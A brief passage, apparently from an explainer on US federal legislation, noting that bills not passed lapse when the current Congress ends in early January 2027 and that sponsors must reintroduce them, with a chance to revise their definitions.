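Any federal bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills, which gives them a chance to reconsider the definitions before a committee votes.
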